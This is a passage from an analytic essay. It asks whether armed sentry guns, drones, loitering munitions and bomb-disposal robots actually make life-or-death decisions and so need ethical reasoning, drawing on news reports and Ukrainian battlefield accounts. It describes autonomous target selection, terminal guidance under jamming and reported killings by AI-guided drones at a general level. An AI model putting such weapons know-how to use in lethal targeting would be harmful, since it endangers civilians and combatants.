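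The army is also considering using robots inside the zone. Bahk (2026) reported in *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* that, after a North Korean mine injured three South Korean soldiers in September 2026, the army chief proposed sending robots and drones on dangerous missions there. Officials are still studying how to do this safely, because a robot might stray across the line into the North.

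The 서울신문 editorial *실탄 없는 중기관총 GP 경계… 軍마저 긴장 끈 놓았나* (2026) criticized one army corps for keeping the K-6 machine guns at its border posts unloaded to prevent accidental firing. This is a very simple safety measure, but the editorial complained that it also made the posts slower to respond to an attack. According to the editorial, the joint chiefs of staff said nobody had told them about the practice.

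Elsewhere, most newer turrets are designed to shoot at drones. Bullfrog, made by the American company Allen Control Systems, is an ordinary M240 machine gun on a rotating mount, with a camera and software that finds and tracks the target. The Pentagon tested it in 2024. An operator gives the order to fire, though the company has said the gun could technically fire without one. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel turret has shot down an attack drone with no human input. Automatic fire is easier to justify against drones, because the target is a machine and a mistake usually wastes only ammunition. A mistake can still kill someone if the gun hits a friendly aircraft or a house behind the target.

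Ukraine has also used armed ground robots to hold positions. Its Third Assault Brigade reported that a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun held one front-line position without infantry for about six weeks in 2025, apart from breaks for ammunition and maintenance. Operators controlled the robot remotely, and it did not have to choose whom to shoot in order to protect the soldiers who would otherwise have been in the trench.

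### An illustrative calculation

Even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms if real intruders are rare. In an invented example, a border system detects 10,000 people and animals over some period, and 10 of them are hostile. Its classifier catches 99% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
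| Not hostile | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| All | 109.8 | 9,890.2 | 10,000 |

The system raises about 110 alarms, and only 9.9 of them, or about 9%, are real. The classifier is wrong about only a small share of the harmless cases, but there are so many of them that false alarms outnumber intruders ten to one.

If an operator checks each alarm, a false alarm only requires a look at a screen, though after a hundred of them the operator may stop looking carefully. A gun that fires by itself shoots at about a hundred harmless targets to stop ten hostile ones. Many of the hundred would be deer and wild boar. According to StrategyPage, the "intruder" on the Korean border is usually an animal.

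If better software wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless cases, about half the alarms would be real. The share would be even higher with the original classifier if 1,000 of the 10,000 were hostile, as in a mass attack. It would then flag 990 attackers and 90 others, so 92% of its alarms would be real. The same gun could therefore be dangerously unreliable on an ordinary night but fairly reliable during an invasion. This supports Velez-Green's argument about waves of attackers, but it gives no reason to leave the gun on automatic at other times.

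The example also overstates what the existing guns can do, because it assumes a classifier that can recognise hostility. Their classifiers recognise people, so even one that distinguished people from animals perfectly would still flag every refugee.

Someone could program a gun to take these odds into account and hold its fire when an alarm is probably false. But if it fired on alarms with a 92% chance of being real, about one shot in twelve would still be aimed at someone or something harmless. Arithmetic alone is not enough to decide whether that is acceptable. An engineer or commander can set a threshold in advance, which would make the gun an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. The argument for ethical machines needs cases where no fixed threshold would be adequate. Guarding a fence in peacetime does not seem to be one, since the gun can refer every alarm to a person.

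### A defector with raised hands

According to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to identify any human in the demilitarized zone as an enemy. Under this rule, the robot would identify a North Korean walking south through the zone with both hands in the air as an enemy, because the rule only depends on whether the software detects a human.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to consider who a person is and what they are doing. In case of doubt, the laws of war require attackers to presume that the person is a civilian. It would be unlawful to shoot the defector whether he is a civilian or a surrendering soldier. Presuming that everyone who enters an area is hostile reverses the legal presumption and judges people by their location instead of their identity and conduct.

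The SGR-A1's makers addressed part of the problem by enabling the gun to recognise surrender, and Human Rights Watch published a photograph of a test in which a soldier gives himself up. In effect, the gun treats everyone as an enemy unless they make a gesture that its camera recognises. This would probably save a defector who makes that gesture, if the light is good enough. It would not save a woman with a child in her arms, a wounded man who can lift only one hand, or anyone crawling. Defectors have good reason to crawl, since North Korean guards may shoot them in the back, so the people most in need of protection can look very much like infiltrators.

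In October 2012 a North Korean soldier crossed the border fences unseen and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to defect. The incident embarrassed the South Korean army and is a good argument for better sensors. It is also a strong reason not to let guns fire automatically, because an automatic gun that detected him would have killed a man who wanted to surrender.

A human operator can talk to someone on the screen, wait, or send a patrol. StrategyPage says that a warning usually persuades people crossing the line to identify themselves or turn around. Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade reported in July 2025 that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots. They could do so because people were watching through the cameras and could accept the surrender.

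The main defence of the rule is that the zone has no civilians in it. Velez-Green argues that its heavy fortifications keep them out, and that most refugees from the North go around it, through China, Laos and Thailand. He concludes that anyone who comes within range of the gun can reasonably be presumed a combatant. He accepts that the same rule would do more harm than good on the US-Mexico border. SIPRI reports that some legal commentators similarly think fully automatic fire could be lawful where it is reasonable to assume that no civilians are present and the circumstances make the force proportionate. Others reply that a gun that cannot distinguish civilians or judge proportionality is unlawful in fully automatic mode anywhere.

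This defence is incomplete because fortifications reduce the number of civilians in the zone, while the presumption depends on their share of those who enter. Infiltrators are also rare. According to StrategyPage, most crossing incidents involve North Koreans trying to escape their country. If that is right, the rule would misclassify most of the people it was applied to, however few they were.

The zone is also less empty than it was. 박 (2026), in *북한군 MDL 근접하자…軍, DMZ ‘감시 사각지대’ 없앤다*, writes that fortification work has brought North Korean troops close to the military demarcation line, which runs down the middle of the zone. In June 2024 about twenty of them, most carrying tools, strayed across the line and went back after South Korean soldiers fired warning shots. A gun that classified these men as enemy troops would have been correct, but killing them could still have started the fighting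 that the guns are there to prevent.

The line's yellow metal signs, 99 centimetres wide and 50 high, were in place by September 1954. Many have since disappeared, which is the subject of a column by 오 (2026), *사라진 표지판, 흔들리는 방아쇠…'공세적 DMZ 작전'의 딜레마*. South Korea has good reason to put up new signs, because they would help people who are lost. The signs would not change anyone's legal status, so a civilian who walked past one would still be a civilian.

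A more modest version of the defence holds up. George Lucas, a professor of ethics at the US Naval Postgraduate School, told TribLIVE that a robot sentry would be a good thing if it gave warnings more carefully than a Korean soldier and was less likely to shoot the wrong person. That is a fair standard. In a strip where almost nobody goes, even a crude automatic gun might kill fewer innocent people in a year than frightened conscripts would. But that would be because the fence and the minefields keep people away, so the argument supports controlling where guns are used and doesn't show that they need to reason about ethics. As long as the defector has to walk for several minutes before he comes into range, there is also time to call a person to the screen.

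## Armed unmanned aircraft and loitering munitions

A sentry gun stays in one place, so its owners can control who comes near, but an armed aircraft travels to its targets, sometimes hundreds of kilometres from anyone who could double-check the target. An enemy can also jam the operator's radio link. The aircraft's behaviour when that link fails is a good guide to how its makers have divided decisions between people and software.

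### The Reaper and its crew

The American MQ-9 Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, has a crew of two, who may sit in Nevada while the aircraft flies over Asia. The pilot flies the aircraft and releases its weapons. The sensor operator works the cameras and holds a laser spot on the target to guide a Hellfire missile. Analysts watch the same video, and a commander approves the strike. The crew may still have a few seconds after launch to divert the missile. If a child walks into the picture, the sensor operator can move the laser spot to open ground, and the missile will follow it.

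The autopilot holds height and speed, circles a point and follows a list of waypoints. Newer Reapers can also take off and land by themselves. None of this requires the software to identify anything on the ground.

Satellite links sometimes drop out, so the crew loads a route for that event and updates it during the flight. If the link fails, the Reaper flies the route without firing, circles while the crew tries to reconnect, and eventually heads for home. This arrangement can go wrong. In September 2009 a crew lost control of a Reaper over Afghanistan, and an American fighter shot it down as it approached the northern border. The Reaper was not looking for targets, so it posed the same danger as any other runaway aeroplane.

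The Reaper therefore gives the first premise almost no support. The same is true of the Predator, which had a very similar division of work, although Moor cited its growing use as a reason to take machine ethics seriously.

### Combat aircraft that fly themselves

Under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, the US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets to accompany its crewed fighters. Two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025, and testing continued in 2026. A person gives these aircraft a task, and software handles most of the flying. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes the programme's approach as "compliance by design", meaning that engineers build legal and operational limits into the aircraft from the start and a person keeps the final decision to use force.

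Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing makes, shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile in December 2025. The crew of a separate radar aircraft authorised the shot. They saw the target as a track on a screen, produced by the sensors of several aircraft, rather than on video as a Reaper crew might. Approving the shot therefore meant relying on the sensors and software. That may be reasonable in air combat, because few civilian aircraft fly over a battle and those that do usually broadcast their identity.

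It is less clear what such an aircraft should do if jamming cuts it off from the person who authorises its weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but not human approval of every shot. Small Wars Journal points out that the directive leaves some doubt about what is appropriate, especially under jamming, and urges the Pentagon to specify when weapons may operate without a person in the loop. In the tests so far, people authorise the weapons, so the tests don't support the first premise either.

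### Harpy and Harop

The Harpy compares radar signals with a library that its operators supply, and it can attack without a link to them. Air-defence crews often switch off their radar when they think a missile is coming, and a missile that homes in on the signal then has nothing to follow. The Harpy can circle for hours until the radar comes back on.

The Harop, from the same Israeli company, adds a camera and a data link, so an operator can watch the video, pick the target and call off the dive at a late stage. The Harop can also home in on radar signals by itself, and in 2017 SIPRI counted it as one of four loitering munitions that could find and attack targets without human help.

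A human operator probably chose the target in the Harop's best-known lethal strike. In April 2016 an Azerbaijani Harop hit a bus taking Armenian volunteers to the fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh, and Armenian officials reported seven deaths. A bus gives off no radar signal for a Harop to home in on, so an operator almost certainly picked it out on the video. When India used Harops against Pakistani air defences in May 2025, there were radars for them to home in on, but public accounts don't establish whether an operator selected each target.

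The Harpy is a better example for the premise, since it may kill a radar's crew when it finds a match. But a signal that matches a library of military radars nearly always comes from a military radar, so whoever chose that category has already largely settled how to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. Writing such a library for trucks would be much harder, let alone for people.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

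In March 2021 the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo on the country, reported on the previous year's fighting. The Tripoli government's forces had driven back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that unmanned aircraft or autonomous weapons had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers and supply convoys. It gave the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge, as an example of an autonomous weapon. It added that such weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". News outlets then described the Kargu-2 as the first drone to hunt people by itself.

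The panel's report does not establish that a Kargu-2 attacked anyone autonomously in Libya. Its use of the word "or" leaves open whether remotely piloted aircraft or autonomous weapons hunted people down. The panel described no particular attack by a Kargu-2 and attributed no death to one. Wreckage can prove that the drone was in Libya, but it rarely proves how it was used, and an operator can steer a Kargu-2 by hand. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. His denial is not decisive, because STM had earlier advertised the drone's autonomy and had good reason to play it down after the bad publicity.

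The phrase about connectivity is also ambiguous. A drone might attack without a link because it searches for its own targets, or because its operator had chosen a target, such as a truck, just before jamming cut the connection.

### Finishing an attack without the operator

Terminal guidance lets attack drones in Ukraine keep steering towards a target after losing contact with the operator. The operator of a small first-person-view drone steers it by live video, but the signal weakens as the drone drops behind trees and buildings, and jammers near the target often block what is left. With terminal guidance, the operator marks a vehicle while the picture is still good, and the software then finds the same shape in each new frame and steers towards it. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry describes a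 similar switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach of larger drones. These also navigate by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite images. American Tomahawk cruise missiles already matched images of the ground in the 1980s, as AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* notes in a survey of Russian weapons.

Reaper engineers and Ukrainian drone-makers have dealt with a lost control link in opposite ways because the Reaper is expensive and meant to return, while an attack drone is cheap and will be destroyed in use anyway.

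The most quoted figures on hit rates come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS that drew on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. It put the success rate at around 10 to 20% for drones that need constant manual control and around 70 to 80% for drones with autonomous navigation. At those rates, one hit takes on average five to ten manually controlled drones, or fewer than one and a half drones with autonomous navigation. This fits CSIS's other finding, that one or two drones could often do a job that used to take eight or nine.

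The improvement may be smaller than it looks. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* quotes an unnamed Ukrainian official who said in 2024 that manual drones were hitting 30 to 50% of the time. A rate of 70 to 80% would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as high as that, rather than at least 3.5 times. Ukrainian forces also expected these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", not at an exact point. A strike a few metres off may still wreck the truck, but it would also hit anyone standing in those few metres.

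Some users were unimpressed by AI targeting. A Ukrainian soldier whose unit had tried it told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" that coped badly with vehicles moving over rough ground. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who used to chair Ukraine's AI committee, said that the Russians had done better by attaching fibre-optic cable to their drones. Nobody can jam a cable, so the operator keeps control until impact. Trailing cables have turned out to be a good way of keeping a person in charge, although they looked vulnerable on the ground robots of the 1980s.

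Terminal guidance has spread quickly since then. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. In June 2025 *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War) reported that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying the target. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale AI targeting to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for the fixed-wing drones that attack supply routes far behind the front.

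The largest number is for the Hornet, an American-made fixed-wing attack drone. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used that many in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. Outside counts are much lower. RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute, reports 130 medium-range strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, but includes only those that analysts could assess. Even 10,000 Hornets in three months is few compared with the millions of short-range drones that Ukraine makes each year. The bigger uncertainty is how many of those short-range drones carry terminal guidance.

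In all these attacks the operator has chosen the target, and the software only has to track it. The software may still follow the wrong vehicle if, for example, a marked lorry drives under a bridge and a similar-looking bus comes out first. The remedy would be better tracking, or a rule that the drone must dive into open ground when it loses its target, neither of which involves ethical reasoning.

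### Drones that choose

The division of work between operator and software changes if the software marks the target itself. Ukraine's Hornet drones can apparently do this already. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an anonymous officer of the Azov corps says that each unit takes a section of road and sends drones along it "in hunting mode". Intelligence staff set the priorities, such as a type of vehicle with a type of cargo. The software can recognise that type and attack without an operator, which helps a unit launch several drones at once. The officer said that corps policy reserves the decision to strike "exclusively" for the operator, but moments earlier he had said that a person "usually" makes it. Russian trucks have since appeared with white zebra stripes, apparently to confuse the software.

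It is therefore hard to tell what "AI guidance and targeting" meant in most of those 10,000 strikes. The software may have picked out the trucks or only followed them. RSIS calls the homing semi-autonomous, which suggests that people usually chose the targets.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said in June 2026 that ten Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers about two years earlier, near the town of Chasiv Yar, without a human choosing the targets. Once switched to "Terminator mode", the drones reportedly cut their own communications and searched for targets. He is the only source for the claim, and Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, Ukraine bans fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, although officials were discussing with companies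 whether to loosen the rule.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports that the drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. If so, they had little to classify, because whoever drew the boundary had already decided that everyone inside it was an enemy, much as Samsung's engineers had decided for the Korean border zone. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported that a NATO-backed Swedish drone chose a target and bombed it. People had drawn the map for that drone too. Such a map can keep a drone away from a town, but it doesn't help the drone distinguish a farmer inside the boundary from a soldier.

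Russia's use of such drones is better documented. Bondar concluded in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026) that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian analysts found that it had a computer powerful enough to recognise objects but none of the communication parts an operator would need. V2Us also flew in groups and seemed to coordinate using visual markings. Bondar wrote that Russia had kept using the drone despite civilian casualties.

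The strongest case so far is an attack on Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026) reconstructed it for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Russian operators programmed a Molniya, a small drone that resembles a model aeroplane, to fly to a particular petrol station and pick the exact target there itself, most likely a propane tank. The drone hit a wall on the way in and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men.

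*NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian exile news site Meduza, lists the evidence that nobody was steering the drones. They had cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers on board. The one in the fatal drone was not encrypted, so they could see its stored terrain images and the code for the kinds of object it would attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own.

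This is far more evidence than the Libya panel had, though most of it comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in publicising Russian killer robots. The reporters examined two other drones, but the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the article. Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. That fits her remark in April only if the earlier casualties were injuries or the evidence for them was weaker.

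If the investigators are right, software chose a target at Zaporizhzhia in an attack that killed people, but the operators chose the petrol station. The software's error was to fly the drone into a wall. Local officials say Russia has been aiming these drones at civilian objects, and if this drone was aimed at one, the attack was already unlawful at launch. The drone might also fall outside the new definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, as the UN group's chair reads it, because the operators picked the location.

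A drone that could recognise people as well as propane tanks might have turned away when it detected Bubynets. Kramer reports that some experts would like to require AI in weapons for roughly this reason, since an artillery shell cannot check what it is about to hit. But such a feature would protect civilians only if the drone's programmers wanted to spare them.

Ukraine is trying out similar weapons. Its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that its forces were testing drones in Crimea that select targets independently. According to Meduza, nobody has reported any deaths from those attacks.

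### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021 an American Reaper fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota in a courtyard in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and American forces had intelligence that another attacker would use a white Toyota Corolla.

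The people who decided to strike had almost everything a petrol-station drone lacks, including a working link, several aircraft overhead and about eight hours of watching the car. They saw Ahmadi and his colleagues load containers of water into it and mistook them for explosives. The military defended the strike for almost three weeks before admitting it was a mistake.

The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and found no violation of the laws of war. He also reported that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before launch, but said the child was easy to miss unless someone was looking for one.

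No machine decided anything in this strike, so it doesn't support the first premise. But it does refute the assumption, often made alongside that premise, that a wrongful death from a drone must result from a machine's bad decision. Software trained to find white Corollas would probably have picked out the same car, for the same bad reason. Other software might have detected the child and stopped the launch, but that would help the case for ethical machines only if the software did better than a second analyst told to look for children.

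### How far the first premise holds

The premise holds for a Harpy that finds a radar target on its own and, if the investigators are right, for the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia. These cases show that some armed aircraft settle uncertain questions on which lives depend, but not that most armed drones kill this way. The Reaper's crew chooses its targets, and the available evidence suggests that most Ukrainian operators do too.

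That could change without anyone building a new aircraft. According to the Azov officer, the Hornet's software can already do the whole job, but the unit's policy keeps a person involved. Commanders who lack operators or whose links keep failing have an obvious reason to relax such a policy. Some Ukrainian developers are wary of going that far, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, but Russia has apparently begun to do so.

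Such a change would matter most on the supply roads. A tanker carrying fuel to an army is a lawful target, while one carrying heating oil to a village is not, and from above they may look identical. An operator who knows which depot the tanker left, or who has watched the road all morning, may be able to tell which it is, but software that recognises only the shape of a tanker cannot, however sharp its camera. If the software attacks anyway, it has in effect decided whether the driver may be killed without anyone considering who he is. This is a stronger case for the first premise than anything on the Korean border, where a person can study the screen for several minutes. However, public evidence does not yet show how often, if ever, a drone on those roads has made that choice alone.

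## Bomb-disposal robots

People can die if a bomb-disposal robot fails, but the robot makes almost no choices, unlike the software that may already be choosing which trucks to attack on Ukrainian supply roads. Much of the case for ethical machines relies on the idea that a machine needs to reason about ethics if it works where lives are at stake, and bomb-disposal robots are a good test of that idea.

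### A robot and a suspected bomb

The two best-known models are American. TALON is a tracked vehicle about the size of a lawnmower. PackBot is small enough for one person to carry, and its maker has delivered more than 4,000 of them, according to FLIR's *PackBot® 510*. In the U.S. Army's *Future sustainers acquire robotics knowledge during phase 1 of EOD specialist course*, an instructor says American doctrine requires a bomb-disposal team to make its first approach to a homemade bomb with a robot, and to keep working remotely if it can.

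Suppose a patrol notices disturbed earth beside a road. The team stops well short of it, and an operator drives a TALON out by radio. Army Technology's *TALON Tracked Military Robot* gives the radio's range as 500 to 800 metres. The robot carries up to seven cameras, and the operator moves one in close to look for thin wires or exposed bits of explosive, according to DVIDS, the American military's media service. If the technician concludes it is a bomb, the operator brings the robot back and the team loads it with a block of explosive. The operator drives it out again and sets the block beside the bomb. In *Talon Robot on IED Patrol*, a soldier in Afghanistan recognises a pressure plate, a yellow jug and a mine on his screen, but he needs approval from his battalion and from the unit in charge of the area before he can blow them up.

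The automatic functions are modest. A PackBot that tips over can right itself, and NASA mentions software that takes over routine tasks and guards against accidental misuse. According to Wevolver, the control unit stores arm positions, so the operator need not move each joint separately. Peraton, which makes the rival ANDROS robots, offers an arm that can replay or reverse its last movements. When some later robots lose the radio signal, they can back up along their own tracks until they regain it. PackBot's designers built its firing system to follow a rule of the trade, that a single operator is responsible for both loading and firing the device that breaks bombs apart. Building in this rule makes PackBot an implicit ethical agent in Moor's terms.

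The technicians judge whether the object is a bomb, what might set it off, and whether to destroy it on the spot. Carpenter (2013), in *The Quiet Professional*, a study of American bomb-disposal personnel, reports that everyone may contribute but the team leader makes the final decision. The leader also puts on a heavy protective suit and walks to the bomb when the robot can't do the job. One master sergeant told her that robots sometimes lost their connection or got tangled in the tube that sets off the charge, and someone then had to fetch them.

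### A charged situation and a moral role

Several supporters of machine ethics have claimed that robots will need moral reasoning because they will inevitably work in places like hospitals and battlefields. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, reply that being in a morally charged situation is different from being given a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt the frail people around it, so its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but nobody asks it to reason about ethics. A heart monitor in intensive care doesn't reason about ethics either.

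Their most useful example is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's speech and breathing whether someone is having a heart attack. It gives the estimate to the call handler, who decides what to do. They conclude that Corti has no moral role, although a life may depend on what it detects.

They argue that the danger of a robot's workplace does not make moral reasoning inevitable. A robot with no moral role there needs moral reasoning no more than a hospital coffee machine does. If the robot does have a moral role, somebody chose to give it that role, and Corti shows that whoever did so could have kept it for a person.

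TALON fits the first half of the dilemma. Lives are at stake where it works, but people make every judgement that matters, so the robot would have nothing to apply an ethical theory to. Working where lives are at stake is therefore not enough to require ethical reasoning. This refutes the broad version of the argument for ethical machines. It does not refute the narrower version, because the first premise concerns machines that already settle questions on which lives depend, without a person settling them first.

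### Clearing mines in Ukraine

Mine clearance is moving closer to that kind of machine. *우크라 지뢰 제거에 드론·AI 투입…위험한 작업도 원격으로* (이, 2026) relays a Guardian report that Ukraine now uses drones, AI and remote-controlled equipment to find and remove mines. The search is the most automated part. Jasper Baur, a co-founder of the American company Safe Pro AI, described its system to the news agency Ukrinform in November 2026. An ordinary commercial drone photographs a field before anyone enters it. Software trained on more than 100,000 images of real mines and other explosives then scans each photograph and marks what it finds on a map, which deminers use to decide where to start.

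Baur said the system had made about 60,000 confirmed finds in Ukraine. He also cited a study by Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines, in which the software produced 4.4 times as many finds as drones used without it. That is good evidence that people looking at drone pictures miss a great deal. But confirmed finds include only the explosives that were found, so they can't be used to work out how many mines the software misses. The software also looks for explosives on the surface, so it may miss buried mines.

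Robots are also taking over some mine clearing. In September 2026 Ukraine's Third Army Corps became the country's first unit to clear mines with ground robots during an offensive, according to Ukrinform's *Third Army Corps uses ground robots for mine clearance and assault support*. Baba Aissa (2026), in *30 km déminés en deux nuits*, reports that the robots cleared 30 kilometres in two nights, where two companies of deminers would have needed about a week. But a farmer who will plough the same ground every spring needs much more certainty that it is clear than an army opening a route for an attack, which may accept some missed mines because waiting is also dangerous.

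The size of the task makes faster methods attractive. *Ukraine demines over 1,300 hectares in September* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukraine's military cleared 1,347 hectares in September 2026, out of some 132,000 square kilometres that may be contaminated. At that rate the job would take more than 800 years. Yet Ukrinform's figures show that Ukraine returned about 5,000 square kilometres to safe use in 2026. Other organisations clear mines too, but nobody could have searched that much ground metre by metre. Most of it was probably returned because surveyors concluded it had never been mined.

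Mines are also getting harder to clear. Hewitson and Timtchenko (2026), in *Ukraine Rethinks Mine Clearance for a New Age*, describe the Russian POM-3, which detects movement from vibrations in the ground, and old anti-vehicle mines with new programmable fuses. A technician used to be able to pull a device from a distance and treat it as safe if it did not explode. Some fuses now wait for a set time or react to a nearby magnetic field, so this test is no longer reliable. Taking the device apart to check it may set it off. Hewitson and Timtchenko therefore expect machines to help most by identifying devices before anyone goes near them.

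### Declaring a field safe

A false alarm only delays a deminer, but a missed mine can blow off a farmer's leg or kill a child years later. The reverse is true of an automatic sentry gun, where false alarms are the errors that kill people. According to the defence ministry page that Hewitson and Timtchenko cite, anti-personnel mines have harmed over 1,000 civilians since the full-scale invasion. Even a very good detector misses some explosives. If Baur's 60,000 finds were 99% of the explosives in the fields his company has surveyed, about 600 would still be there.

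What people do with the part of the map that shows no mines therefore matters a great deal. If deminers search that ground anyway, the software only advises them, as Corti does. But if an official releases every field the software has passed and nobody else looks, the software decides whether a strip is safe to walk on, and nobody will discover a mistake until someone steps there. An official's signature on the certificate would change little if the official had no other evidence.

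Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that Corti has no moral role because a person is still in charge and responsible for the decision. By that test, the official keeps the moral role here, but only formally, because the official knows nothing about that strip except what the map shows. They never say exactly what makes a role moral, and without that we can't tell whether the software has been given one.

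Whether there is a mine under a path is a question of fact that better detectors or a second search can help answer, but how sure anyone must be before children use the path is a moral question. It involves weighing the danger against the harm of keeping families off their land, perhaps for decades. People can set the standard in advance, for example by requiring two independent searches near a school and one in a remote wood. Software that applied such a standard would be doing dangerous work without making moral decisions. It would have a moral role only if officials let it weigh these harms itself, such as by accepting a higher risk in one village because the harvest there was urgent. Nothing in the reports from Ukraine suggests that anyone has done this.

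So the unchecked map meets the first premise of the argument for ethical machines. But the farmer needs the software to miss fewer mines, and an ethical theory would not help it detect them. The farmer also needs someone to check a sample of the fields the software marks as safe.

### SWORDS in Iraq

Soldiers who had used TALON to dispose of bombs soon wanted an armed version. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*, engineers needed six months and about $2 million to fit it with weapons. They called the result SWORDS. The army sent three to Iraq in 2007, each with a light machine gun that a soldier aimed and fired from a terminal.

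The armed robots never went on patrol. Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* reported that senior army leaders worried about safety and that the robots stayed behind sandbags. *Gun-toting robots* lists "involuntary movements" among the reasons, and adds that a child with a baseball bat could have defeated one. In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, the army official in charge of such equipment, said that a gun had "started moving when it was not intended to move". The Register joked about a rebellion in *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008). Popular Mechanics, which had interviewed Fahey, reported that the army had pulled the robots off the battlefield before they fired a shot at the enemy. *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) corrected part of that story, reporting that the robots were still in the country, and repeated Fahey's assurance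 that none had ever fired when it wasn't supposed to.

A soldier would have decided whether to shoot, and senior officers decided that none of the three robots should be sent to seek combat. The unwanted movement, however, was a fault that nobody chose. It could still have killed someone if the gun had swung round while a soldier was firing. Better controls would reduce that danger, as the sandbags did more crudely.

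The successor, MAARS, was larger and carried a heavier machine gun and grenade launchers. It too always had a human controller. At a 2008 demonstration, it returned fire after a mock hostage rescue, and soldiers drove the robots with something like a video-game controller, according to the U.S. Army. Armed ground robots became common only with the war in Ukraine. Ground robots of all kinds carried out more than 25,000 missions there in August 2026, including supply runs, evacuations and combat, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*.

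### The Dallas police robot

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson shot dead five police officers at a protest in Dallas and wounded seven others. Police cornered him in a college building, where hours of negotiation and gunfire followed. *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (James, 2016), a briefing for Congress, describes how the police chief, David Brown, then told his tactical team to find a way to stop Johnson without putting more officers in danger. The team used its bomb-disposal robot, a remote-controlled ANDROS, to place a pound of explosive behind a wall next to him, and the explosion killed him.

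Brown later said that using the robot was his own choice, according to KFYO's *Grand jury clears Dallas police in 2016 sniper shooting*. He explained that talks with Johnson had got nowhere and that his officers were still in danger. FOX 2 Detroit's *No charges against Dallas police for killing July 7 ambush sniper* reports that his command staff agreed to the plan. A grand jury declined to charge the officers. The authorities withheld the transcripts of the negotiations, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018), so outsiders cannot easily judge whether talking had failed, though they know that Brown made the decision.

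The robot had no more independence that night than on any other call. One expert James quotes compared it to a sniper rifle, since both let police kill from a distance. Another worried that distance makes force easier to use. That worry has some merit, because an officer using a remote control is in less danger and may be able to wait longer. But it concerns when police chiefs should permit such attacks, and James suggests that Congress could make written limits a condition of funding.

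### Attachment to the robots

Operators sometimes talk about these machines as if they were colleagues. Carpenter interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel about their robots. All of them defined a robot as a tool or a machine, but many had named theirs. One army sergeant called his TALON Elly and coaxed it along with "C'mon honey". Another said that his team slept in its truck with a robot named Danielle so that the youngest man would have "a woman to cuddle with". A navy man who had lost a robot to a bomb described feeling anger, some sadness, and relief that it had not been him, and ended with "Poor little fella". Others mostly felt frustration, including one who recalled robots that would suddenly start spinning in circles.

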